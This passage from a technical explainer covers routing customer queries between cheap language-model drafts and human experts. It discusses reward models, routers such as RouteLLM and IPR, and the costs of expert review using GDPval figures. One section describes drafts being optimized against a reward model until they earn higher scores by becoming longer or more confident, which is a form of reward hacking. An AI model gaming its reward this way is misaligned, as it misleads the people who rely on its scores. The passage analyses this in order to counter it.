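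The checks also make errors. On MMLU, the program failed to find the chosen answer letter in 12.4% of the smallest model's answers and 5.4% of the largest model's, so treating those answers as wrong would overstate the gain from deferral. It is also risky to use a judge's errors on questions with right answers to correct its scores elsewhere. The same judge understated the gain on MMLU and overstated it on MedQA, so a correction based on one would have made the estimate for the other worse. Customer letters differ from both question sets more than the two sets differ from each other.

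## Reward models and human preferences as the source of the score

A reward model, like a judge model, takes a query and an answer and returns a score. A judge follows written instructions, but a reward model learns from many cases in which someone chose between two answers to the same prompt. Reward models are often small enough to score millions of answers, and their scores rarely tie, so they are a popular source of training data for routers.

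### What the comparisons determine

Developers usually train reward models under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₀ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance. Training maximizes the average of log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where y₊ is the answer the rater chose and y₋ is the one the rater rejected.

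Both answers in each comparison belong to the same prompt. Adding an amount b(x) that depends only on the prompt therefore raises both rewards equally and leaves every difference, and the training loss, unchanged. No quantity of comparisons can determine b(x). Here are two reward models that fit the same comparisons equally well, because the second only adds 2 to every answer about the dead laptop:

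| Query | Draft's reward | Expert's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, both reward models | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Laptop, first reward model | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Laptop, second reward model | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

A rule that defers when the difference exceeds 1 sends the laptop query to the expert under both reward models. A rule that defers any query whose draft scores below 1.3 defers both queries under the first reward model. It defers only the invoice query under the second, although the expert would barely improve that answer.

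b(x) therefore doesn't affect a comparison of two answerers on the same query. A single cutoff for all queries requires assuming that a given reward means the same quality on every prompt. A cascade might use such a cutoff because the expert hasn't answered yet. Alternatively, the shop can predict the expert's average reward on this query from past answers and compare the draft's actual reward with that prediction. This removes b(x) to the extent that it is predictable from the query.

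Some evidence suggests that b(x) isn't arbitrary in practice. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict a model's average reward from the prompt alone, which random offsets would have made much harder. They speculate about two possible reasons. Reward models are trained on many prompts with few answers each, which may favor one shared scale, and refusals may get low rewards on every prompt. But predictable rewards aren't necessarily comparable across prompts. If a reward model gave every mathematics answer 2 extra points, its rewards would be easy to predict, but a global cutoff would still defer too few mathematics queries.

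### A likely win can be a small win

Suppose a technician's reply differs from the draft only in spelling the customer's name correctly. Nine raters in ten would pick it, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.2. The correction might add 0.01 to the quality score, or 20 cents if a full unit is worth $20. On another query, the draft tells the customer to charge a swollen battery and the technician warns against it. If only six raters in ten notice the danger and pick the technician's reply, the reward difference is 0.41, but the quality score might rise by 0.60, or $12. The reward difference is more than five times as large for the spelling correction as for the battery warning, even though the warning improves quality far more.

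Comparisons measure how consistently people prefer one answer to another. This consistency tracks the difference in value between the answers only if raters disagree more when less is at stake, and if the relationship between disagreement and stakes is the same for every query. An obvious but trivial flaw breaks this pattern because raters agree about it, and so does a serious flaw that many of them miss.

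The probability p that the expert's answer is better can still be turned into a deferral rule if the size of the improvement is known. Suppose the expert's answer is better by d when it wins and worse by d when it loses, with no ties. The gain from deferral is then (2p − 1)d, and deferring pays when

p > 1/2 + (c_e − c_m)/(2dV)

If the extra cost c_e − c_m is $4 and V is $20, the threshold on p is 0.7 for d = 0.5 and 0.9 for d = 0.25. For d = 0.1, no probability is high enough. A single cutoff on p is right for all queries only if d is about the same across them.

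A model can also win often by a small margin because its answers are consistent. Hasanaliyev and colleagues prove that if two models' rewards vary around their averages with a spread of at most s, and one average is higher by Δ, the model with the higher average wins at least 1 − exp(−Δ²/4s²) of the time. If Δ is three times s, that model wins at least 89% of the time. When s is 0.01, this requires a Δ of only 0.03.

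Training pairs that contain only a chosen and a rejected answer leave out ties, which carry information about the size of a preference. In *IPR*, Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers from Claude 3 Haiku with answers from the more expensive Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet won 31.73% of comparisons, Haiku won 11.28%, and 52.85% were ties (the published shares add up to about 96%). In most comparisons, people saw no difference or preferred Haiku's answer, but leaving out the ties gives Sonnet a 74% win rate and makes it look like the clear choice.

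### Routing on the probability of a win

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) presented an early router built on human preferences. The router estimates the probability that a strong model beats a weak one on a query and uses the strong model if that probability is at least α. Raising α saves money because fewer queries go to the strong model.

Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of the votes on average, so they sorted the models into ten tiers, treating the top two as strong and the third as weak. They kept the query and the winner from each vote and discarded the answers. For some routers they added about 120,000 comparisons of GPT-4 with Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open model. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, which cost about $700 to collect. For other routers they added about 1,500 multiple-choice questions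 with known answers.

The table shows the share of queries that a router had to send to GPT-4 to recover half the score gap between Mixtral and GPT-4. The router uses matrix factorization, a technique from recommendation systems that represents models and queries as lists of numbers. MT Bench has 160 open-ended questions graded by a language model, and GSM8K contains school math problems.

| Test | Random routing | Trained on votes | Trained on votes and added labels |
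|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 49.0% | 25.3% | 13.4% (judge) |
| MMLU | 50.1% | 45.0% | 35.5% (known answers) |
| GSM8K | 50.0% | 53.6% | 38.8% (judge) |

Human votes alone helped on open-ended questions but barely or not at all elsewhere. Adding judge labels greatly improved results on MT Bench, though this could partly reflect a judge's preferences, since a model graded both the added training data and the test. But the same labels helped on GSM8K, where answers are right or wrong, so they do contain information about difficulty. They also compare the two models under test, which most of the votes don't, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of that match from the benefit of using a judge.

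The paper's largest cost saving, a factor of 3.66, is the 49.03% for random routing divided by the 13.40% for the router at the same score, although a table caption describes it as a saving over GPT-4. That score is 8.8 on MT Bench, against GPT-4's 9.3, which the paper calls 95% of GPT-4's quality. Since 8.8 is halfway between the scores of Mixtral and GPT-4, Mixtral alone scores about 8.3, or 89% of GPT-4's score.

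The rule also doesn't distinguish ties from losses. Suppose the strong model wins 40% of the time on two queries, but otherwise ties on the first and loses on the second. The rule makes the same decision for both because the win probability is the same, even though deferral improves the average answer on the first query and makes it worse on the second.

Without retraining, the routers also worked on two new pairs, Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. The matrix factorization router needed the stronger model for 31.9% and 25.8% of queries, respectively, to recover half of the gap. It seems to have learned which queries are hard in general, so it can rank them usefully for a new pair. But it gives a query the same probability for every pair, and that can't be an accurate win rate for all of them, so an operator who changes models has to choose α again.

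### Predicting each model's reward

Hasanaliyev and colleagues instead predict the average reward that each model would earn on a prompt. They took 4,000 prompts in four categories (coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat) and had five open models answer each prompt 32 times. A reward model scored the answers, and the average became the training target. The predictor is a linear model on an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the prompt. The router then picks the model i with the highest value of

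predicted reward of i − λ · cost of i

where cost is proportional to the model's size and λ sets how much cost matters.

This rule doesn't require the offset b(x) to be predictable. The predictors use ridge regression, which is linear in its targets, so if they train on the same prompts, subtracting one model's predicted reward from another's gives the same result as training a single predictor on the difference in rewards. The offset cancels in that difference, so it doesn't affect the decision.

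On new prompts, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average reward with one reward model, and 22% to 45% with two others. Within a category, they were sometimes worse than guessing the category's average. These figures alone are weak evidence about routing, because all five models could share much of the variance, which would cancel out when the models are compared. In the more informative routing test, the router got closer to the best possible reward at a given cost than any fixed model or random routing. It roughly matched or beat a baseline that knew each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. It also did about as well as Zooter, an earlier router that jointly learns every model's chance of winning.

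In a separate test, predicting two models' rewards identified the winner just as well as a classifier trained on that specific pair did. This takes one predictor per model instead of one classifier per pair, so adding a model requires only scored samples of its own answers. A shop could add a technician the same way, using scored samples of the technician's past replies.

The main routing test uses the same reward model for training and evaluation, so it shows that rewards are predictable but doesn't establish that people would like the chosen answers. Another test used correctness as the reward on 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and the router still beat Zooter and nearly matched the category baseline. For open-ended answers, λ remains hard to set because it converts computing cost into units of reward, and one unit can represent an error as minor as a misspelled name or as serious as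 a dangerous battery.

### A tolerance for lower quality

IPR, which stands for Intelligent Prompt Routing, runs on Amazon's cloud platform. Feng and colleagues scored the answers to about 1.5 million prompts with a Skywork reward model of 27 billion parameters, on a scale from 0 to 1. A network learned to predict each model's score from the prompt. The user sets a tolerance τ between 0 and 1, and the system picks the cheapest model whose predicted score is at least

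(1 − τ) · (highest predicted score)

At τ = 0 only the model with the best prediction qualifies, and at τ = 1 every model does.

b(x) can change this rule's decision, even though the rule compares models on the same query. Suppose the strong model's prediction is 0.80, the cheap model's is 0.73, and τ is 0.1. The threshold is 0.72, so the cheap model qualifies. Subtracting 0.40 from both predictions gives 0.40 and 0.33, and the threshold becomes 0.36. The system now selects the strong model, even though the gap is still 0.07.

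Feng and colleagues also tried setting the threshold as a fraction of the distance between the best and worst predictions, which does cancel b(x). It performed about as well overall, but they preferred the first rule because quality and cost changed more smoothly with τ. With only two models, the weaker prediction is the bottom of the range, so that model doesn't qualify until τ reaches 1. A fixed margin t avoids both problems. The cheap model qualifies if its prediction is within t of the best, and setting t to the extra cost divided by V gives the deferral rule for graded answers.

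One version of the router matched the average reward of the strongest Claude model at 43.9% lower cost, sending 54% of prompts to a Haiku model. A router with perfect knowledge of the scores would have saved 70.5%. Feng and colleagues also collected human ratings on 895 non-coding prompts and found that people ranked the models as expected. They report these ratings separately for each model, which doesn't show whether people found the router's choices as good as always using Sonnet.

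The paper draws two conclusions about training that seem to conflict. The main text suggests that ranking models correctly matters more than scoring them precisely, because larger predictors reduced the error in the scores more than they improved routing. But an appendix argues that magnitude matters more, because training on the scores themselves saved 31.3% of the cost, against 26.6% for each of two losses based on ranking. Both results make sense if routing depends mainly on the gap between two models' scores. An error that shifts every model's score on a prompt equally doesn't change the gap. But a predictor that learns only the order of the models doesn't estimate the size of the gap, so it can't be used to check whether the gap is within the tolerance.

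### Sampling several cheap answers first

A cheap model's best answer out of several is often better than its first. *BEST-Route* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) presents a router that chooses both a model and how many answers to sample from it. The router estimates how likely the best of n answers from a small model is to match one answer from GPT-4o, then searches for the cheapest option that meets a quality threshold.

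All quality scores come from ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. To choose among the samples with less compute, Ding and colleagues trained a smaller reward model to imitate it. They generated 20 answers to each training query, scored them with ArmoRM, kept the best, median and worst, and trained the smaller model on pairs of these with the Bradley-Terry loss. This loss suits the task because the smaller model only compares answers to the same query.

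Ding and colleagues report cost reductions of up to 60% with a performance loss of less than 1%. As with BARTScore, a percentage of a reward has no fixed meaning, because the reward's zero point is arbitrary. ArmoRM also provides both the training labels and the main test scores, so any tendency to overrate certain answers raises the reported quality too. Ding and colleagues did check ArmoRM separately, and their method would work with human ratings instead.

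### Whose preference counts

The customer, the technician and the shop's owner may each prefer a different reply. A customer can judge whether a reply is clear but may not know whether the repair is right. RouteLLM's votes come from visitors to a public website, who often can't tell whether an answer is right either. When a mistake could be harmful, the people comparing answers should be able to recognize it.

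An average preference can also hide differences between groups of users. Suppose beginners prefer the draft's step-by-step instructions, and an equal number of hobbyists prefer a technician's one-line diagnosis. The overall preference is 50%, so the reward difference is zero and the system never defers. But if the diagnosis is worth 0.3 more to a hobbyist, deferring for hobbyists would add $6 of quality at a cost of $4. To do this, the router needs information about the user as well as the question.

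Changing the reward model can change whose preferences the system follows. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models on every possible one-token answer to questions about values. Models trained for similar purposes scored these answers quite differently, and the wording of the question also strongly affected the scores.

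*RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) lets users judge routers directly. Several routers each recommend a model for a user's query within the same budget. The two models with the most recommendations answer, and the user votes without seeing which models they are, what they cost or how long they took. Hiding the cost is right for estimating team utility, because if the votes already reflected cost, a system that then subtracted it would count it twice. A router gets no score if its recommendation isn't one of the final two, so it gets no credit for correctly picking a model that few other routers recommend.

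Users can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both bad". A "both bad" vote gives some information about absolute quality, which Bradley-Terry training lacks because it uses only reward differences. Two excellent answers and two useless ones can each have a reward difference of zero, but only the useless pair suggests that someone else should answer. RouteJudge gives each router half a point for a tie and nothing when both answers are bad.

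By June 8, 2026, the platform had only 109 votes for 19 routers. Win rates ranged from 18.18% for the router that Ding and colleagues had trained on BARTScore to 80.00% for NIRT-Router. RouteLLM's matrix factorization router ranked first by Elo, a rating that also accounts for the strength of opponents, but another RouteLLM method won only 27.27%, so the results don't establish that training on preferences beats training on BARTScore. Even for a router in all 109 votes, the win rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Lai and colleagues call the results preliminary.

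### Scoring answers written by people

Reward models learn mostly from text that language models wrote. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians (2025)* notes that such text varies less than human writing and contains fewer unusual examples. A technician's terse reply may therefore be unlike anything in a reward model's training data.

Several studies from 2025 show that reward models can favor one source or style over another:

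- *RewardBench 2 (2025)* found that reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tulu models rank answers from their own family slightly higher than other reward models do.
- *CHARM (2025)* found that reward models systematically give some language models higher scores than human preferences justify.
- *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog (2025)* compared answers that differed in one feature at a time. The models under test favored structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. On average, such features had a correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

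These studies examine answers from language models, and none directly tests experts' own writing. They give reason to expect a bias against unformatted human replies but don't show how large it would be. A reward model may also overrate some human answers, since these can be long and well structured too.

As with a judge's scores, subtracting one reward from the other doesn't remove a bias toward one answerer. If the draft's style earns it an extra reward of 1 and 73% of people prefer the technician's reply, the two get the same reward and the measured gain is zero.

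*CHARM* corrects reward models with Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from human votes. A shop could do something similar on a small scale with blind comparisons between technicians' replies and drafts. If the reward model predicts that technicians win 50% of comparisons but they win 73%, adding 1 to their rewards corrects the average. As with judge scores, one correction isn't enough if the bias varies by topic.

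Another option is to make the reward model less sensitive to style. *BiasReducer (2026)* estimates how strongly features such as length and confidence affect a reward model, then edits only its final layer. Across five reward models, one version improved results on three benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. These results are useful evidence for model-written answers, but they may not carry over to comparing a technician's reply with a draft, because the two differ in many ways at once.

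### Optimizing against the reward model's errors

A deferral rule that keeps drafts with high rewards will keep both good drafts and drafts that the reward model scores too high. These overrated drafts matter more when the system has more freedom to search for high rewards. A router that uses only the query can exploit only reward errors predictable from the query, such as a tendency to score one model's medical prose too high. A cascade also uses the draft, so it can also keep a particular answer whose score is too high by chance.

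Sampling several drafts makes the problem worse. Suppose five drafts are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will be too high by 0.116 on average. If a technician's reply is truly better by 0.25, it is worth $5 more and justifies the $4 fee. But the technician's single reply isn't overscored in this way, so its measured gain over the highest-scoring draft averages about 0.134, or $2.68, and the shop sends the draft. To avoid this, the shop can choose a draft with one set of scores and decide whether to defer with another set whose errors are independent. In BEST-Route, the smaller reward model learns from ArmoRM, so the two are likely to share errors.

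Training the first model against the same reward model is more dangerous. The drafts then earn higher rewards, partly by becoming better and partly by becoming longer or more confident. Either kind of change shrinks the reward model's estimate of the gain from deferral, so technicians receive fewer queries. A second reward model helps only if it doesn't reward the same features. People should therefore regularly compare a random sample of the drafts that the system kept with technicians' answers to the same queries, because technicians would otherwise never see those drafts.

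## The cost of human writing, review and repair

The deferral rule depends on the expert's cost as well as a quality score. So far the technician has cost a flat $4 per reply, which assumes the technician ignores the model's draft and writes a new reply. The shop could instead have the technician read the draft and either approve it or start over, or have the technician correct the draft's errors. These jobs take different amounts of time, so whether a query is worth deferring can depend on which job the technician does.

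### Three jobs and their costs

Let H be the cost of writing an answer from scratch, M the cost of the model's draft, R the cost of reviewing it and w the probability that the reviewer accepts it. Let F be the average cost of repairing a draft that the reviewer doesn't accept.

| Job | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Write from scratch | H |
| Review, and write a new answer if the draft fails | M + R + (1 − w)H |
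| Review, and repair the draft if it fails | M + R + (1 − w)F |

Reviewing drafts takes less time than writing answers when wH > M + R, meaning that the writing time saved on accepted drafts exceeds the time spent producing and reading all of them. Repairing a failed draft instead of rewriting it saves a further H − F, so review with repair can save time even when the reviewer accepts very few drafts.

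Take the queries from earlier where half the drafts score 0.9, half score 0.3, and a technician's own reply scores 0.85. A full unit of quality is worth $20. Suppose a review costs $1 and always identifies the bad drafts, and the technician can bring a bad draft up to 0.85 for another $1.50. Ignoring the cent for the draft, the shop's options are:

| What the technician does | Average quality | Labor cost | Team utility |
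|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the shop sends every draft) | 0.60 | $0 | $12.00 |
| Writes every reply | 0.85 | $4.00 | $13.00 |
| Reviews, rewrites the failures | 0.875 | $3.00 | $14.50 |
| Reviews, repairs the failures | 0.875 | $1.75 | $15.75 |

A deferral rule that charges $4 per query would defer too little, because repair costs less than half that here. The repaired reply might be worse than a fresh one, for example if the technician keeps the draft's mistaken diagnosis and only tidies the wording. But repair saves $2.50 per bad draft compared with rewriting, so it is still the better choice as long as repaired replies score above 0.725.

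### Measuring professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public figures for H, R and w. This OpenAI benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a legal memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck.

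OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and had experts from the relevant occupation grade the results. The experts saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each one against a professional's work. The blinding wasn't perfect, because models have recognizable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

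Professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes for each of these 220 tasks, which costs $361 at the median wage for each occupation. Reviewing took an average of 109 minutes and cost $86. OpenAI measured review time from how long graders spent the first time they saw a task.

### When a draft saves the expert time

Suppose a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H. This is less than H when

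w > (M + R)/H

The model takes only a few minutes, so the break-even win rate is about 109/404, or 27%. Below that rate, the professional spends more time reading bad drafts than the good ones save. The break-even win rate for cost is 86/361, or 24%.

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the formula to four OpenAI models. In the table, 1x is the speed or cost of a professional working without AI, and higher is better:

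| Model | Win rate | Speed with no review | Speed, one try | Speed, unlimited tries | Cost improvement, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x | 0.90x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x | 1.13x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x | 1.18x |

GPT-5 produces a deliverable 90 times as fast as a professional, but a professional who uses it finishes only 1.12 times as fast as without it, saving about 44 minutes out of 404. GPT-4o is the fastest model in the table, but using it would slow the professional down.

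The column for unlimited tries assumes that the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, which takes (M + R)/w on average. The break-even is the same as for one try, because each attempt takes M + R and has a chance w of saving H. Retrying therefore increases both the benefit of a model above the break-even and the loss from one below it.

This column also assumes that tries are independent, so a model that has just failed is as likely to succeed on its second try as it was on its first. Suppose instead that GPT-5 succeeds 78% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 39% and one try still gives 1.12x. Allowing a second try would raise this to 1.21x if every try had a 39% chance of success, but with the split it lowers the figure to 1.02x, because most second tries go to tasks that the model can't do. Patwardhan and colleagues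 point out that the assumption can also make the figure too low, because a professional learns from the first failure, writes a better prompt and reviews the next draft faster.

### What the formula leaves out

The speeds in the table can be reproduced from the averages of H, R and w alone, which assumes that a win is equally likely on long and short tasks. But the models won most often on tasks of under two hours and less often as tasks got longer. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and half take 708, and the model wins 60% of the short ones and 18% of the long ones. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but accepted drafts would save an average of 94 minutes per task. That is less than the 109 minutes for review, so the model would slow professionals down overall.

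The averages are also uncertain. A summary table in the same paper gives a mean time of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for these 220 tasks, which would make the break-even win rate 19%. The median is 5 hours, and a task of that length with an average review time would need a win rate of 36% to break even.

The review time may be too high for this purpose, since graders were comparing deliverables and not just checking one. A professional who rejects a draft has also read the request and the files by then, so won't need the full 404 minutes to do the task. The formula also assumes that nobody reviews the professional's own work and that it is always good enough. If a supervisor spends 109 minutes reviewing that work, the break-even falls to about 21%.

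Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that lost. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", for work that is harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar".

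A client who accepts anything usable would therefore take about 82% of GPT-5's deliverables, made up of the 39% that won and 71% of the rest. By that standard, trying the model once makes the professional 2.2 times as fast, compared with 1.12 times when the draft has to match a professional's work. Since the model and the drafts are the same in both cases, most of the apparent benefit of review depends on what the reviewer will accept.

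The formula also has no term for catastrophic errors, an omission Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If 3% of losing drafts are catastrophic, then about 1.8% of all drafts are. These do no harm if reviewers catch every one. GPT-5 saves $54 per task with one try, but if reviewers missed one catastrophic draft in ten, that saving would disappear once each missed draft cost about $30,000.

Reviewers probably miss some, since experts often disagree about which deliverable is better. On a scale that counts a tie as half a win, two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. Two graders who flipped coins would agree about half the time, so the experts beat chance by about 21 points and the automated grader by about 16. The automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, also agreed less with people when it graded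 the work of capable OpenAI models, so it is a poor substitute for expert graders when estimating w for drafts written by an OpenAI model.

### The missing repair term

Patwardhan and colleagues call their method "try 1 time, then fix it", but the formula charges the full 404 minutes for the fix. It describes rewriting. With repair, the condition for saving time becomes

M + R + (1 − w)F < H

With GDPval's averages, this holds even if every draft needs repair, as long as a repair takes less than about 295 minutes, or 73% of the time to write from scratch. GPT-4o's slowdown to 0.87x would become a gain if fixing its failed drafts took less than 83% of the time to write from scratch. If fixing GPT-5's failed drafts took half as long as replacing them, its speedup would rise from 1.12x to 1.71x.

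F seems to vary a lot, because drafts lost for different reasons. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they hadn't followed the instructions. Some formatting failures were very easy to fix. A better prompt removed all the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. The same prompt reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64% and raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points. A professional could fix such formatting errors in much less than 404 minutes. Fixing a financial model built on the wrong assumption may take longer, because finding the error may require redoing the analysis.

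Translators call this kind of work post-editing. Software can count the words they change, but that count may not reflect how much time the work takes. Changing "three seconds" to "thirty seconds" in the laptop reply is a one-word edit, but the technician may have to check the manual to know that it is needed. Testimonials are even less informative. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) mentions engineers who needed surprisingly little correction to the model's code, but it doesn't report how long the corrections took.

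A shop can measure F by timing its technicians, but it should choose at random which failed drafts they repair and which they rewrite. If technicians choose for themselves, they will repair the drafts that are nearly right and rewrite the others, so the average repair time will be too low an estimate for a typical failed draft.

### What newer models change

All four models in the GDPval table are from 2024 or 2025. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reported wins or ties for GPT-5.2 Thinking in 70.9% of comparisons. It also gives 38.8% for GPT-5, almost the same as the 39.0% in the original table, so that table's win rates probably include ties. In April 2026 OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and lower figures for three other recent models. Here is what these rates imply if H and R stay at their 2025 averages and each model takes as long as GPT-5 did, about 4.5 minutes:

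| Model | Wins or ties | Expected time, one try | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 360 minutes | 1.12x |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 246 minutes | 1.64x |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 231 minutes | 1.75x |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 193 minutes | 2.09x |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 182 minutes | 2.22x |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 174 minutes | 2.32x |

Every newer model is far above the 27% break-even, so on tasks like these it now makes sense to start with a model's draft. But review takes 109 of the 174 minutes with GPT-5.5, so even a model that never lost would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast. Most of the remaining time savings have to come from faster or fewer reviews.

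There seem to be no newer win rates against people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives Elo ratings on GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol would win about 56% of their comparisons under the usual Elo formula. These ratings only compare models with each other, so they can't replace w. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval at all.

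These win rates also come from unusually clear requests. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. A customer who writes "my laptop is dead" gives even less detail. The share of good drafts needed to break even is also higher for short answers, because it depends on the ratio of R to H. A technician who can write a reply in five minutes and needs three to check a draft saves time only if more than 60% of drafts are good enough.

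### When the expert already uses AI

All of these comparisons are between the model and a professional working without AI, but many professionals now use it. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the comparison changes when the professional has AI too.

Their study uses the same 220 tasks but new work by experts, some of whom worked alone and some with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 in a chat window. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared each AI system's output with an expert's. The net value of an output is

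Y × (expert's hours) × (median hourly wage) − cost of running the AI

where Y is 1 for a win or tie and 0 for a loss. This is a pass bar, set at the level of the expert's work. Zeinali and colleagues chose it to be conservative about partial credit, and a losing draft that needs a five-minute repair counts as worthless.

They then divided net value by the energy used. The open model GLM 5.2 produced $72.27 of net value per task, the most of five models, and used 0.430 megajoules, or about 0.12 kilowatt-hours. Gemma 4 31B produced 56% as much value with 23% of the energy, or about 2.5 times as much value per joule. Value per joule is useful to someone with a fixed supply of energy, but a business that can buy more electricity should still prefer GLM 5.2, which earns about $32 more per task after running costs. Running another model on eight GPUs instead of one took 22% less time but used 3.24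 times the energy, for about the same value.

GLM 5.2's net value per joule fell by 70% when Zeinali and colleagues compared it with experts who used AI instead of unaided experts. The model's outputs, running costs and energy use were the same in both comparisons. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of experts with AI only about half as often, and each win was worth less because these experts took about 23% less time. Half as many wins, each worth 23% less, would leave about 38% of the value, which accounts for most of the fall. The rest probably reflects the unchanged running costs and the loss of wins on more valuable tasks.

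Some of the lost wins may be due to the judge, Gemini. The assisted experts' work contains text from Claude, and judge models can favor the style of language models. Gemini's verdicts agreed with human experts' in 23 of 32 comparisons, but that sample is too small to rule out this bias. The assisted and unassisted work also came from different people.

AI assistance makes deferral more attractive because it improves the expert's answer and lowers its cost. Suppose a draft would score 0.68, a technician working alone would score 0.85 for $4, and a technician with AI would score 0.90 for $3.08. The gain from deferring to the unaided technician is worth $3.40, less than the $4 cost, so the shop sends the draft. With AI, the gain is worth $4.40, more than the $3.08 cost, so the shop defers. A deferral rule trained on replies that technicians wrote before they had AI would still send the draft.

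In the deferral rule, faster experts lower c_e but don't change the value of a good answer, so the 70% figure shouldn't be subtracted from V. Zeinali and colleagues instead value an output by the labor it replaces, so the value they assign to a contract falls if lawyers write contracts faster, even though the client gets the same contract.

AI assistance also raises the win rate at which reviewing a model's finished draft breaks even. If assistance cuts GDPval's 404 minutes by 23%, to 311, a 109-minute review needs a win rate of 35%. Combining the category results in *Joules-to-GDP* with its weights gives GLM 5.2 a win-or-tie rate of about 58% against unassisted experts, and so about 29% against assisted ones. GLM 5.2 took about 23 minutes per task, so trying it once would make an expert working alone about 1.34 times as fast, but would slow an expert who already uses AI to 0.88 times their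 usual speed. This is only a rough illustration because it combines two studies with different experts and weights, but it shows how a model can look useful compared with unassisted experts when a business's experts already use AI.

The 23% is also some evidence about repair, because the assisted experts' recorded time includes prompting, waiting, review and correction. If review took 27% of the time needed to write from scratch, as in GDPval, then prompting, waiting and correction together took about 50%. F would then be well below H, but not near zero. On some tasks, experts took longer with AI than without it.

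*Joules-to-GDP* leaves out the cost of having someone review the AI's output. GDPval's reviews cost $86 on average, more than GLM 5.2's net value of $72.27 per task. The two studies aren't directly comparable, but a business that reviews every output could easily spend most of the model's net value on review.

### Reviewing where it can change the answer

Reviewing everything also becomes less efficient as models improve. At GPT-5's win rate, GDPval's reviewers would spend $141 for each losing draft they find. At GPT-5.5's rate, they would spend $570 to find one and another $361 to replace it. Unless a better deliverable is worth $931 more than the losing draft, the business should review only some drafts.

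The obvious choice is to review the drafts most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes reviewers' time on errors they can't fix. They rank answers by

review value = risk × correctability × impact / review cost

Suppose one draft has a 90% chance of misdiagnosing a laptop, but the technician has only a 10% chance of correcting a wrong diagnosis without seeing the machine. Another draft has a 50% chance of quoting the wrong price, which the technician can always correct from the price list. If both errors matter equally and both reviews cost the same, the review value is 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) for the diagnosis and 0.50 (0.5 × 1) for the price, so the technician should check the price.

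This is close to the deferral rule for graded answers. If impact is the dollar loss from an error, then risk times correctability times impact is the expected gain from review in dollars. When the reviewers' time is fixed, dividing this gain by the cost of review gives the order in which to review answers. A business that can buy more of their time should subtract the cost from the gain instead, and review every answer for which the result is positive.

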